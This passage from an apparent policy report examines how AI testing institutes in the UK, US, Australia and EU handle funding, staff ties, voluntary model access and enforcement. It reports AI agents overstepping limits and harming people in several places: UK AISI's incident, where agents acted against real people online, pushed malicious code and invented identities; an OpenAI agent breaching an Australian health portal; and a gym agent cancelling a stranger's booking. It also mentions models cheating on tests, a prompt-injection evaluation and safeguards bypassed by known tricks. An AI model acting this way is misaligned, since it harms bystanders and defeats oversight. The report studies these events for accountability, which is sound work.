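In the late 1970s, American regulators and carmakers distrusted each other's science. A 1977 law required carmakers to show that their vehicles did not endanger public health, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) doubted it could trust the industry's research. Charles Powers, an executive at an engine company, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, proposed a nonprofit that both sides would fund. It became the Health Effects Institute (HEI), which received about $3 million a year from each side.

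Guston and colleagues describe how the institute worked in 2000. The two sponsors approved the members of the board, which then acted independently. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, who had investigated President Nixon over Watergate. The institute asked the sponsors what they needed to know, but a committee of outside experts chose the projects and oversaw the scientists who carried them out. A separate committee, which had no part in choosing the projects, reviewed the final report. The institute published that review together with the scientists' report.

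This last arrangement targets one of the problems Lundh and his colleagues found. If a scientist's conclusions go beyond the results, other experts will point this out in the same volume.

The equal split also works because the funders want different answers. Carmakers would usually prefer to hear that exhaust is less harmful, and a regulator that has already set strict limits would rather not hear that it was wrong. GISERA also has several funders, but some are Australian state governments that collect royalties on gas and so gain from more drilling.

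Harvard's Six Cities study followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 the researchers reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied heavily on this study and a larger one when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Companies facing large costs wanted the raw data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

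Harvard asked HEI to arrange an independent reanalysis. The institute chose a team that had no part in the original work, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first checked the data against the original records and repeated the calculations, getting 28% where Harvard had reported 26%. It then tried other statistical methods and added factors that Harvard had left out, such as local economic conditions. In 2000 it reported that the link between particles and deaths largely held up, with some complications, including a stronger link among people with less education.

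A body that got half its funding from the car industry had confirmed a finding the industry would have liked to see overturned, which is about as good a sign of independence as one case can give. Some politicians still demanded the raw data, and in January 2021 the EPA issued a rule giving less weight to studies whose data were not public. A court struck the rule down within weeks.

The arrangement also had drawbacks. A 1993 National Academy of Sciences review found HEI's research good but often too late or not relevant enough, and advised it to find more sponsors and worry less about keeping its funding balanced. HEI's budget had stayed near $6 million because its founders had not provided for increases. The institute has since broadened its research, including a programme on oil and gas, and gained more sponsors, but in recent years it has still described its core funds as typically half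 from the EPA and half from vehicle makers.

### Company ties at the AI testing bodies

NPL could in principle come to depend on selling services to the companies it assesses. NPL (2026) reports revenue of £200.8 million for 2025, of which £95.1 million came from the government programme that maintains the country's measurement standards. The other £105.6 million also included government money, for large projects such as a national timing network and a laboratory for testing telecoms equipment. NPL says its revenue comes mainly from long-term government contracts and competitive grants. The science department owns NPL and has a seat on its board, so a minister has far more financial influence over NPL than any AI developer does.

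The government also pays for UK AISI's work, but the institute has some ties to developers' money. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on keeping AI systems under human control. Anthropic was among the backers, and Amazon's cloud business offered computing credits. The fund doesn't pay for UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's models, but officials who want a backer to renew its support might be less willing to embarrass that company.

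Staff link the agencies to AI developers more closely than money does. UK AISI recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind, and he had earlier worked at OpenAI. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. People also move from government to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US centre, joined Anthropic in 2025. Later that year Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister had persuaded developers to let the UK test their models, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and said he would give the pay to charity.

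A testing body can't avoid all ties to industry without losing the people who know how frontier models work, and former employees can also be a company's toughest critics. NIST had no elliptic-curve experts when it accepted an algorithm from the NSA that probably contained a back door. A testing institute that hired nobody from AI companies might have to rely in the same way on what developers told it.

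The risk depends on what ties remain. A tester who still owns shares in a former employer gains if the company does well, and those shares can be worth more than years of a civil servant's pay. A tester who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be agreeable now. Another Cochrane review looked at articles that sum up the medical evidence on a question, and found that those with financial ties to drug or device companies reached favourable conclusions about twice as often as others (risk ratio 1.98, confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11). Two of the studies it drew on compared the articles' results and found no sign of a difference. If AI testers behave similarly, the influence of old employers is more likely to show in how a report describes a score than in the score itself.

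A past employer can also become a political problem. Unnamed officials reportedly objected to the time the US centre's removed director had spent at Anthropic.

### A chemistry test made with Scale AI

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, which sells training data and testing services, released DualChem, a chemistry test for AI models that it had built with the US centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the two worked under a joint research agreement announced in February 2025. Guston used this type of agreement as an example of a standardised package.

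DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, such as how to make a particular kind of molecule. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

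The government chose the subject, according to Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell. This was the right arrangement because it gave the company less chance to steer the work to suit itself. Scale also kept the questions private.

The remaining problem is that Meta, which develops its own frontier models, part-owns Scale. In June 2025 it bought 49% of the company for about $14 billion and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run its AI work. OpenAI and Google then reportedly cut back their business with Scale, presumably because they didn't want a rival's partner to see their plans. They might now ask who at Scale has seen the questions, and whether Meta's models will face the same test on the same terms. Even if the chemistry is good and nobody suspects cheating, a benchmark loses legitimacy when one competitor part-owns the company that wrote it.

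Scale also sells what it is helping to standardise. Fenkell called the project a possible "blueprint" and said the company could build similar tests in any field the government cared about. He also said the government must interpret the results and make the decisions. But if every later test follows Scale's design, the company will have decided much of how the government measures AI before officials interpret any results. The centre could reduce this problem by writing some of the questions itself, keeping them from Scale, and checking that models score about the same on its questions as on Scale's.

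### Which ties and safeguards matter most

Companies' influence over what an agency examines matters more than their share of its budget. CSIRO's income from Australian companies is too small to give them control over it, but Origin could influence the fracking study by choosing the wells. Drug sponsors likewise get much of their advantage from choosing what their drug is compared with. An AI developer could have similar influence by choosing which version of the model the tester receives, its settings, and the time allowed for testing.

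Payments that a company can stop come next, especially when all the payers want the same answer. Shares and job offers probably matter more than past employment, though the evidence is indirect. One-off fees for routine services, such as calibrating an instrument, matter least because the agency can usually replace a customer who leaves.

The best-supported safeguard is to have researchers publicly commit to a plan before they begin. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when registering such plans became a requirement, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Of 25 published afterwards, only 2 (8%) did. These were not company trials, and other things also changed in those years, but those changes are unlikely to explain the whole drop. An AI testing body could publish the comparisons it will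 make, its pass mark and its number of attempts before it receives a model, while keeping the questions secret.

The record of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) supports publishing independent reviews alongside findings and taking funding from parties with opposed interests. This evidence is encouraging but not strong, because it comes from one well-documented success under hostile scrutiny. Splitting the cost between governments and AI developers would resemble HEI's funding without balancing opposed interests, because many of those governments want their developers to win. Funding from insurers or banks that would lose money if a model failed might provide a better balance.

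An unconditional right to publish is necessary, but GISERA had that protection and still faced fair questions about the six wells. Disclosure alone does even less, since most drug trials declare their sponsors and the gap between sponsored and other trials persists. Rules that make staff sell their shares, stay out of tests on former employers and wait before joining a developer are sensible and cheap, but there is little research on whether they work. Long waiting periods may also drive good applicants away from an institute that competes with AI companies for staff.

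## Testing models that developers hand over voluntarily

Neither the US centre nor UK AISI has a legal right to see a model before release. Each tests what a company offers, when the company offers it, on terms agreed between the institute and the company. Testers can therefore learn little about the product that goes on sale, even if they make no mistakes.

### What each kind of access shows

Testers can run the car-theft test through the public interface alone, sending requests as any customer would. This measures how often the finished product refuses in Swahili, but it doesn't show why. The model may know nothing about stealing cars, it may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked its reply. The reason matters because people find ways around refusals and filters. Companies' terms of service usually forbid customers from trying this, so the US centre's agreements waive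 those terms for its testers, according to a March presentation by NIST (2026).

Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A version without safeguards lets testers see what the model is capable of. If it gives useless advice on stealing a car even when testers try hard to get something better, that is fairly reassuring. If it gives good advice, the public depends on the safeguards, and testers need the ordinary version to find out how strong those are.

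Testers with access to a model's internals can read and change the numbers that make it up. They could retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, as someone who stole a copy might, or look for signs that it had recognised it was being tested. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model. For other models, the developer would have to hand over its most valuable property or let outsiders work on the company's computers. The published terms of the American and British agreements don't mention such access.

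Training records show whether the developer trained the model on requests almost identical to those in the test. If it did, a 98% refusal rate is a poor guide to how the model handles differently worded requests. The AI Security Institute describes its access to companies' development approaches as "privileged" but does not specify whether that covers training records.

### How NIST tests face recognition

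NIST's face recognition programme is the strongest precedent for voluntary testing. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies never see, then publishes the results under each company's name.

NIST tests face recognition software under public rules that are the same for every company. The January 2021 version of its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* doesn't allow anonymous entry. A company can withdraw without any public record of its participation only until NIST receives its software. After that, NIST publishes whatever it finds, and the company agrees not to bring a claim against the agency over the test. In return, NIST promises to protect the software as confidential business information and to use it only for the agreed test. Companies may advertise their results if they add that NIST doesn't endorse them.

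Face recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. It can fail to match two photographs of the same person, or make a false match between photographs of two different people. A false match might let a stranger through a passport gate or lead police to the wrong suspect.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) examined whether these errors fell evenly across the population. It covered 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers and used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images included police mugshots and photographs from visa applications and border crossings. NIST found that most of the algorithms performed differently for different groups.

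False matches, in which a system wrongly matches two strangers, varied most between groups. Their rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100, depending on the algorithm. Many algorithms produced more false matches for African and East Asian faces than for Eastern European ones, although some developed in China did well on East Asian faces. Failures to match two photos of the same person varied much less, often by a factor of less than three.

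The results were embarrassing for an industry that had volunteered for the test, but the industry didn't reject them. In *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, the Security Industry Association, which represents security companies, called the programme the world's most respected evaluator of these algorithms. It used NIST's own data to dispute claims that the technology was inherently biased, pointing out that the differences were "undetectable" in the most accurate algorithms. Critics of face recognition cited the same study for its hundredfold differences. Both sides used the same numbers to argue for opposite conclusions, which is roughly what Star and Griesemer meant by a boundary object.

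Companies have mostly replaced the software that the 2019 figures describe. The programme still runs continuously, and a company can usually submit a new algorithm every four months. NIST has split the work into two parts, according to its *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated 2025). One part tests whether software can identify people, and the other tests software that analyses images, for instance by judging their quality. In March 2026, Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported first entries from Iris ID and a Vietnamese telecoms company, along with new software from half a dozen returning developers.

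### Why companies volunteered, and whether AI developers would

The most visible reason developers take part is advertising. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a large French supplier, announced that its algorithm had top results in NIST's latest test, and said this reaffirmed its leadership. A high rank is worth money because governments buy a lot of face recognition software and want it to be accurate. A small, little-known company may benefit even more.

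Voluntary testing works less well for frontier AI. Developers already advertise high scores on dozens of private tests, so they don't need NIST to show that their models are capable. The tests governments care about most measure danger, and a low score on a chemical weapons test attracts few customers. A high score on a hacking test might attract security companies but alarm regulators.

Face recognition vendors also got a free test on millions of photographs that they couldn't have collected themselves. AI developers get similar help. In September 2025 NIST reported that its centre and UK AISI had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security problems in their systems, and that both companies had made improvements as a result. Governments also know things about weapons and cyberattacks that no company can buy, and the May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified settings.

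A bad result harms a face recognition vendor fairly little, because the vendor is listed among dozens of others and can submit a better algorithm four months later. An AI developer with a bad result would probably be the only one named in the headline.

Bargaining power also depends on the number of companies. If ten of the 99 developers had refused NIST's terms in 2019, the study would have been nearly as good, so NIST could write one set of rules without negotiating. The US centre has to negotiate because it has announced agreements with only five frontier developers, and losing a few would matter much more.

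NIST receives a face recognition algorithm as a finished file, which it can run again if it finds an error, but a frontier model normally stays on the developer's computers, so testers have to send their questions to the company. The company could in principle keep the questions, or alter the model between one day's testing and the next. An agreement can forbid both, but testers would find it hard to check whether the company had complied.

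Governments are deciding how strictly to control AI products, which gives developers a reason to cooperate that face recognition vendors mostly lacked. After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, developers may not regard a request for testing as entirely optional. This gives the testing agency some leverage, but the power behind it belongs to the ministers who control exports.

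### The AI Technology Evaluation

NIST has begun to test other kinds of AI the way it tests face recognition. In its AI Technology Evaluation, set out in a July 2026 road map, data providers supply a private dataset and a task, and model providers submit models for NIST to test on that data. NIST (2026) describes itself as a neutral host and promises a public leaderboard that gives each model's name, its score and the score's uncertainty. It eventually wants hundreds of tests.

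A hospital could find out which model reads its scans best without publishing the scans or running the tests itself. Model providers would learn how their models compare with rivals' on questions that were not in any of the models' training data. NIST will have to watch for companies that supply a dataset and then enter a model trained on it.

The programme started with three tests. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny structures that can trap single electrons), 10,000 on checking variations in human genes and 3,000 on recognising emergencies in images. At launch, NIST had results from one model, listed only as an example. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that a model's results on these few tasks may not carry over to others.

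None of the three tests measures a dangerous ability, so a minister won't learn from the programme whether a model could help someone build a weapon. But the programme does show that NIST can still set strict publication rules in advance, since anyone who submits a model accepts that NIST will post the result. The US centre, in another part of NIST, tests the most powerful models on quite different terms.

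### What the testing agreements say about publication

The centre signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave the centre access to major new models before and after release. The centre planned to work closely with its British counterpart to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The public details of the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added little to these terms. NIST said the new agreements supported information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, and that evaluators from across the government might take part.

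NIST didn't include the agreements' texts in either announcement or mention who may publish a result. But the March presentation lists "confidential sharing of evaluation results" among the things the agreements provide for. The stated purposes of this sharing are to improve safeguards and develop testing methods, not to inform the public.

The newer federal framework for early access to models is even less open. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that only participating companies would see the details. The American campaign group Protect Democracy filed its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) in court on 1 September, seeking the framework's text, its legal authority, the list of participants and the terms on which they joined.

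The British government has published at least one agreement in full. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) runs for 36 months and promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It is voluntary and not legally binding, and it doesn't define priority access, set a minimum testing time or mention who may publish the results.

| | NIST's face tests | US centre's agreements | UK agreement with Google DeepMind |
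|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Public | Not in NIST's announcements | Public |
| What the tester gets | A finished copy of the software | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | "Priority technical access" |
| Who may publish | NIST publishes all results, by name | Not stated | Not stated |
| When a company can pull out | Only before NIST has the software | Not stated | Any time, since nothing binds it |

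The British agreement also covers much more than testing. Google DeepMind will give British scientists early use of its research tools, may lend engineers to government departments, and will explore a version of its Gemini model for government use. The science secretary, whose department contains UK AISI, signed a single document containing both these commitments and the promise of access for testers. The agreement states that taking part won't help or harm the company in competitions for government contracts, but it doesn't address the awkwardness of publishing a harsh report about a partner.

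### Whether access breeds deference

A company that can withdraw its model can punish a tester for an unwelcome finding by sending the next model later or allowing less time to test it. Testers know this, so they may soften their findings without being asked.

The US centre has published more about Chinese models that anyone can download than about American models that developers share by agreement. This fits the worry that the centre defers to companies, but the administration's instructions could also explain it, and an outsider couldn't tell the two explanations apart.

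The security problems that OpenAI and Anthropic fixed in 2025 are a similar case. NIST referred readers to the companies' own blogs for the details, so the public learned about the flaws from the companies, after they had made improvements. NIST may not have been deferring to them, since researchers who find a hole in ordinary software also tell the maker first to avoid helping attackers. But a company that writes the account chooses what to emphasise, and might leave out a flaw it decided not to fix.

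There is also evidence that testers with voluntary access can be blunt. In late 2024, under the first agreements, the American and British institutes published joint results on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They reported that publicly known tricks usually got past the safeguards they tested on Claude. Neither company ended its agreement, and UK AISI has since reported publicly that models cheat on tests.

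The best evidence would be a case in which an agency published a finding over a developer's objection, but outsiders would rarely hear of one because agencies and companies settle such disputes in private. On the evidence available, voluntary access doesn't stop a determined agency from publishing unfavorable findings. It probably affects how much outsiders learn, and when, because no public rule obliges the agency to publish. In NIST's face recognition testing, by contrast, vendors agree to publication before the test begins, so staff don't need courage to publish each poor result.

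### When the tester's own test went wrong

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes one of the institute's own routine tests, in which AI agents tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. The institute ran the test 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

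The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, but this is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. One agent took most of the actions during one long effort, and some later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. The institute had also turned off the companies' filters against cyber misuse and deliberately allowed internet access, to see the most the models could do.

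This is a reasonable test of the institute's candour. It disclosed the problem within about a week of discovering it on 28 July and named the models, including those of a company that helps fund its grants for outside research. It also listed its own mistakes. Some task instructions were wrong, so agents inferred that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access for weaker models and, by its own account, didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

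Other facts make the disclosure somewhat less impressive. The agents had left traces on GitHub, a public website where programmers share code, so someone else might have exposed the incident. Both developers had also just revealed similar episodes of their own (Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*), which made it easier to name them.

The institute's account also favours the institute in places. The institute wrote that this was the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover, and that it had found the problem through its own procedures. But a general security alarm caught the activity three days after it began on 25 July. In Muncaster's article, Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough".

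Some commentators suspected that the incident was a stunt to show off the developers' new models, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. That seems unlikely, since GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its rules and the incident made the institute look careless. Still, the suspicion shows that when an institute works closely with developers, some people will see even an admission of failure as publicity for the developers.

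Everything outsiders know about the cause comes from UK AISI, which made the mistakes. The institute said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, and that the two were still working out its scope. METR has no right to the institute's records, just as the institute has no right to a developer's model, so METR too will review what it is given on terms both sides agree to.

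## Who should measure and who should enforce

UK AISI can ask a developer for access to a model but can't require it, and it can't stop a release if its tests find problems. Governments could give the testers legal powers, or leave them without any and set up a separate regulator that can compel and punish developers. Australia plans a separate regulator, the European Union has put both jobs in one office, and the United States has both inside one department, with no law connecting them.

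### Why testers might do better without the power to punish

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody told the other airlines.

In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report their mistakes and promised not to punish most of those who did. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 the FAA asked NASA, the space agency, to collect the reports instead. NASA does aviation research and has no power over pilots. Its staff remove the names before anyone else sees a report. If the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten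 days, the FAA normally won't impose a fine or suspension. The promise doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

AI testers also need developers to volunteer what they know. A developer's engineers know which prompts get the best chemistry answers from a model, which safeguards worry them, and what odd behaviour they saw during training. If the tester can also fine the developer, the developer's lawyers will want to read every answer first, and the tester may get only what the law requires.

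Enforcement duties can also distort an agency's measurements. For decades, examiners at the FBI's laboratory compared hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects and testified for the prosecution. In 2015 the FBI reported that examiners had made scientifically invalid statements in 257 (96%) of 268 trials in which their testimony had helped the prosecution. Most of them probably believed what they said, but they worked for an organisation that was trying to convict people.

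An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake. A model scores higher when it gets several attempts at each problem, so a regulator that has already announced an investigation will be tempted to put the score from five attempts in the case file instead of the score from one.

### Why testers without power can be ignored

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American transport accidents and can only recommend changes. In 1970, after a head-on train collision in Connecticut, it called for a system that would stop a train automatically when the driver missed a signal. Although the board was widely respected, railways resisted the cost for decades. Congress did not require the system until 2008, a month after a collision near Los Angeles killed 25 people.

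British MPs raised the same worry about UK AISI in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They called the institute's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that it will see models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps they listed in British law include the lack of any power to see models, verify companies' safety claims independently, or halt a release. They wanted ministers, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. They also pointed out that most developers of the leading models are American or Chinese and so outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could probably keep a dangerous model off the British market, but it couldn't stop a foreign company from building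 it.

Evidence from Australia also weakens the candour argument. An OpenAI agent got into a government health portal there in June 2026, and the company didn't tell the government until September. Australia had no AI regulator for OpenAI to fear, so the absence of one doesn't ensure that companies confide promptly.

A tester can still have influence if someone other than the state punishes bad results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, buys cars, crashes them and publishes each car's rating. When it introduced a harder test in 2012, only three of the first 11 luxury cars did acceptably, and manufacturers redesigned many cars over the next few years. Buyers care about crash ratings, and the institute can get a car from any dealer. A tester assessing an unreleased AI model's chemical weapons capabilities has neither advantage.

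The aviation example also supports enforcement. The protection NASA offers pilots is valuable only because the FAA can suspend their licences. Likewise, protection from punishment would be no use to an AI developer that nobody could punish. So the two arguments are compatible, and together they favour a tester without enforcement powers working beside a regulator that has them. The hard part is deciding what the tester must tell the regulator. If the regulator sees everything, a developer gains little from keeping the two bodies separate.

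### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

Suppose a law required models to refuse at least 90% of requests for help with car theft, in any language. A tester sends 500 such requests in Vietnamese, and the model refuses 89%. The expanded uncertainty from the choice of requests is about 2.8 percentage points, so the model's true refusal rate could easily be 88% or 91%.

If the regulator has to prove a breach, it should act only when the score is below about 87%, because a higher score might come from a model that meets the standard. If the company has to prove that its model complies, it needs a score of about 92.5%. A model that scores 89% would avoid a fine under the first rule but be kept off the market under the second.

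The tester can calculate the 2.8 points, but a legislature should decide who gets the benefit of the doubt, because that depends on whether wrongly punishing a company is worse than wrongly clearing a model. British police settled a similar question for speeding with guidance that drivers in a 30 mph zone generally face action from 35 mph. If one body both measures and enforces, it can build the allowance into the score without saying so, and outsiders can't tell how much of the number is measurement and how much is leniency.

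### Australia's plan

The Australian government was unclear at first about what its AI safety institute would be. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, published in November 2025, the ministers Ayres and Charlton (2025) promised it the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law", which sounds like an inspector's job, but also described it as a hub of expertise that would help regulators. That month Chaney (2025), an independent member of parliament, argued that an effective institute had to be well resourced and independent, and should support regulators without being one.

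By July 2026 the government agreed with her on the last point. In *AI Safety Forum*, his speech to safety researchers in Sydney, Charlton said that "AISI works closely with regulators without being a regulator itself." He wanted the existing regulators of consumer law, medicines, workplaces and online safety to deal with AI in their own fields, using laws they already understood. He also described the institute as a national testing capability that had begun testing frontier models with technical partners in its first month. Its staff included people from UK AISI and Google DeepMind, and it had agreements to share methods with the British and Canadian institutes.

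Leaving AI to each sector's regulator works well when a medical device is faulty, but less well when a company's agent gets into a government computer on its own, because no sector's regulator is responsible for how developers contain their models.

On 10 November 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a dedicated AI regulator. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), frontier AI companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and rapidly report incidents to the government. The regulator will be able to impose significant penalties. The rules would cover every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

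Officials said the AI Safety Institute, in the industry department, would carry out the independent assessments rather than the regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A third body, the new Office of AI in the prime minister's department, is to draft national standards, with legislation expected early in 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

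This is close to the arrangement the aviation example supports, and it would give the institute a legal route to models whose developers would prefer not to share them, which UK AISI lacks. But "independent" here means independent of the companies. The institute's staff work for a minister whose department also wants Australian industry to adopt AI. If they found a serious fault in a model the government had just bought for its own use, nothing announced so far would guarantee them the right to publish it.

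The institute already works with frontier developers under voluntary memorandums of understanding. Once the law passes, it may also produce evidence for fining the same companies, and their engineers will want to know in which role it is meeting them. The law could give the regulator the results of mandatory evaluations but not what companies disclose in joint research, much as NASA withholds pilots' names.

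Incident reporting has the same problem, and it is worse. After the OpenAI breach, a rapid government review made 18 recommendations, all of which the government accepted. It advised ministers to consider mandatory reporting of cyber incidents and unintended model behaviour, criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules, and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. Each idea is sensible, but a company that might face prosecution has a strong reason to define "incident" narrowly. The aviation approach would protect prompt reports of near misses and leave cases of actual harm to the regulator. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had no protection for the portal breach, even though Albanese called its direct consequences minor.

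The government hasn't published the full review, apparently for national security reasons. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where capable testers would come from and how anyone would know they were capable. The institute can use British methods but can't get many of its staff from Britain.

### CSIRO's part in the Australian system

CSIRO helps work out how testing should be done. Its Data61 arm, which had worked on the joint test across languages, also supplied expertise for an international test of AI agents, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led one on cybersecurity.

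*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud and leaks strand of the exercise. The testers took 158 tasks, mostly from public datasets, and translated them from English into eight other languages. They gave the tasks to two models acting as agents, asked two other models to judge what the agents did, and had people check the judgements. In some tasks, a user asked the agent to do something harmless, such as read a file, and the file contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent failed if it carried out any part of the harmful instruction or refused the user's harmless request.

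That scoring rule makes sense for research on whether agents are useful as well as safe. But a regulator could hardly fine a company because its agent was too cautious, so it would need the two kinds of failure counted separately. Seah and colleagues say the participants wanted to sort out the methods before focusing on results, because agent testing is so new. A body preparing a prosecution would have had to focus on results.

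CSIRO also leads an Australian project on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The institute and British partners support the project, which studies how people can oversee and verify systems more capable than those they are used to checking. Liming Zhu, a CSIRO research director, illustrated the difficulty in CSIRO's *The decades‑old ‘AI alignment problem’ has finally become a reality* (2026) with the example of an AI assistant asked to book gym classes. It found that the gym's software didn't enforce its own limits, and it cancelled a stranger's reservation to move its user up a waiting list. Zhu argued that adding rules helps, but that nobody can predict every route an agent might find. He also asked who should control the systems that supervise AI, and whether that should be the AI's maker.

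The government could have given the mandatory evaluations to CSIRO instead. CSIRO has its own Act of Parliament and a board, so a minister can't steer it simply by instructing a subordinate. But part of its income comes from joint projects with industry, and a developer might ask whether a competitor's research partner was testing it. If CSIRO checked the institute's methods, and perhaps repeated some of its tests, the government could use CSIRO's greater distance from ministers without making it part of the regulator.

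### The European Union's combined office

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, both tests AI models and helps to enforce the law on them. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

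The AI Act also lets the Commission fine a company for refusing access to a model, so the AI Office, unlike UK AISI, doesn't depend on companies' goodwill. But the Act ties testing closely to enforcement. The Commission may evaluate a model when a company's documents don't settle whether it is complying, or when there are signs of a serious risk across the EU, so a company that receives a request for access will assume it is already under suspicion.

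The Act softens this in a few ways. The office can hold an informal dialogue with a company before requesting access. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, which allows some separation between testing and enforcement within a single procedure, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. Much will depend on whether the Commission uses outside experts in contentious cases and publishes their reports in full.

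The EU AI Office was a competent tester before it could fine anyone. It and two other members of the international network ran the cybersecurity tests of agents, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Its new powers could complicate that work. If a developer told UK AISI in confidence about a weakness, and the British testers wanted to discuss it with colleagues abroad, one of those colleagues would now work for an authority that can fine the developer. Even if Australia fully separated its tester from its regulator, it could still lose companies' confidence if its test results reached the EU office.

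The office may soon show how a combined body handles a difficult case. On 4 December 2026, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month, after their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Both companies had disclosed the escapes themselves. Other developers may keep disclosing such incidents if the Commission treats disclosure as a reason for leniency, but otherwise their lawyers will have a strong argument against doing so.

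### Export controls in the United States

NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, which also decides what American companies may export. On 12 June 2026 the department used its export powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Trump's executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licence, but the October Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* concluded that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

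Officials wrote export controls to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign rivals. The controls let the government act fast, which is valuable if a model is dangerous. But they don't specify which tests a model must take or what it must score, so a developer can't find out in advance how to comply.

This arrangement has the main drawback of a combined body, because Anthropic's engineers have a reason to be guarded when they know that the department receiving their unreleased models can also take models off the market. It lacks the main benefit, which is enforcement based on evidence, since the US centre's findings seem to have had little influence in June. A law could help by requiring the department to publish a technical finding, with its uncertainties, whenever it restricts a model on safety grounds.

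| | Who sets the rules for frontier models | Who tests | Who can penalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | No law specific to frontier models | UK AISI, by agreement | No dedicated regulator |
| Australia (planned) | Office of AI drafts, parliament legislates | AI Safety Institute | New regulator |
| EU | AI Act | AI Office, or experts the Commission appoints | European Commission |
| US | Executive order and export rules | US centre, and the NSA and other agencies for cyber abilities | Commerce Department |

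### Nonprofit evaluators inside the companies

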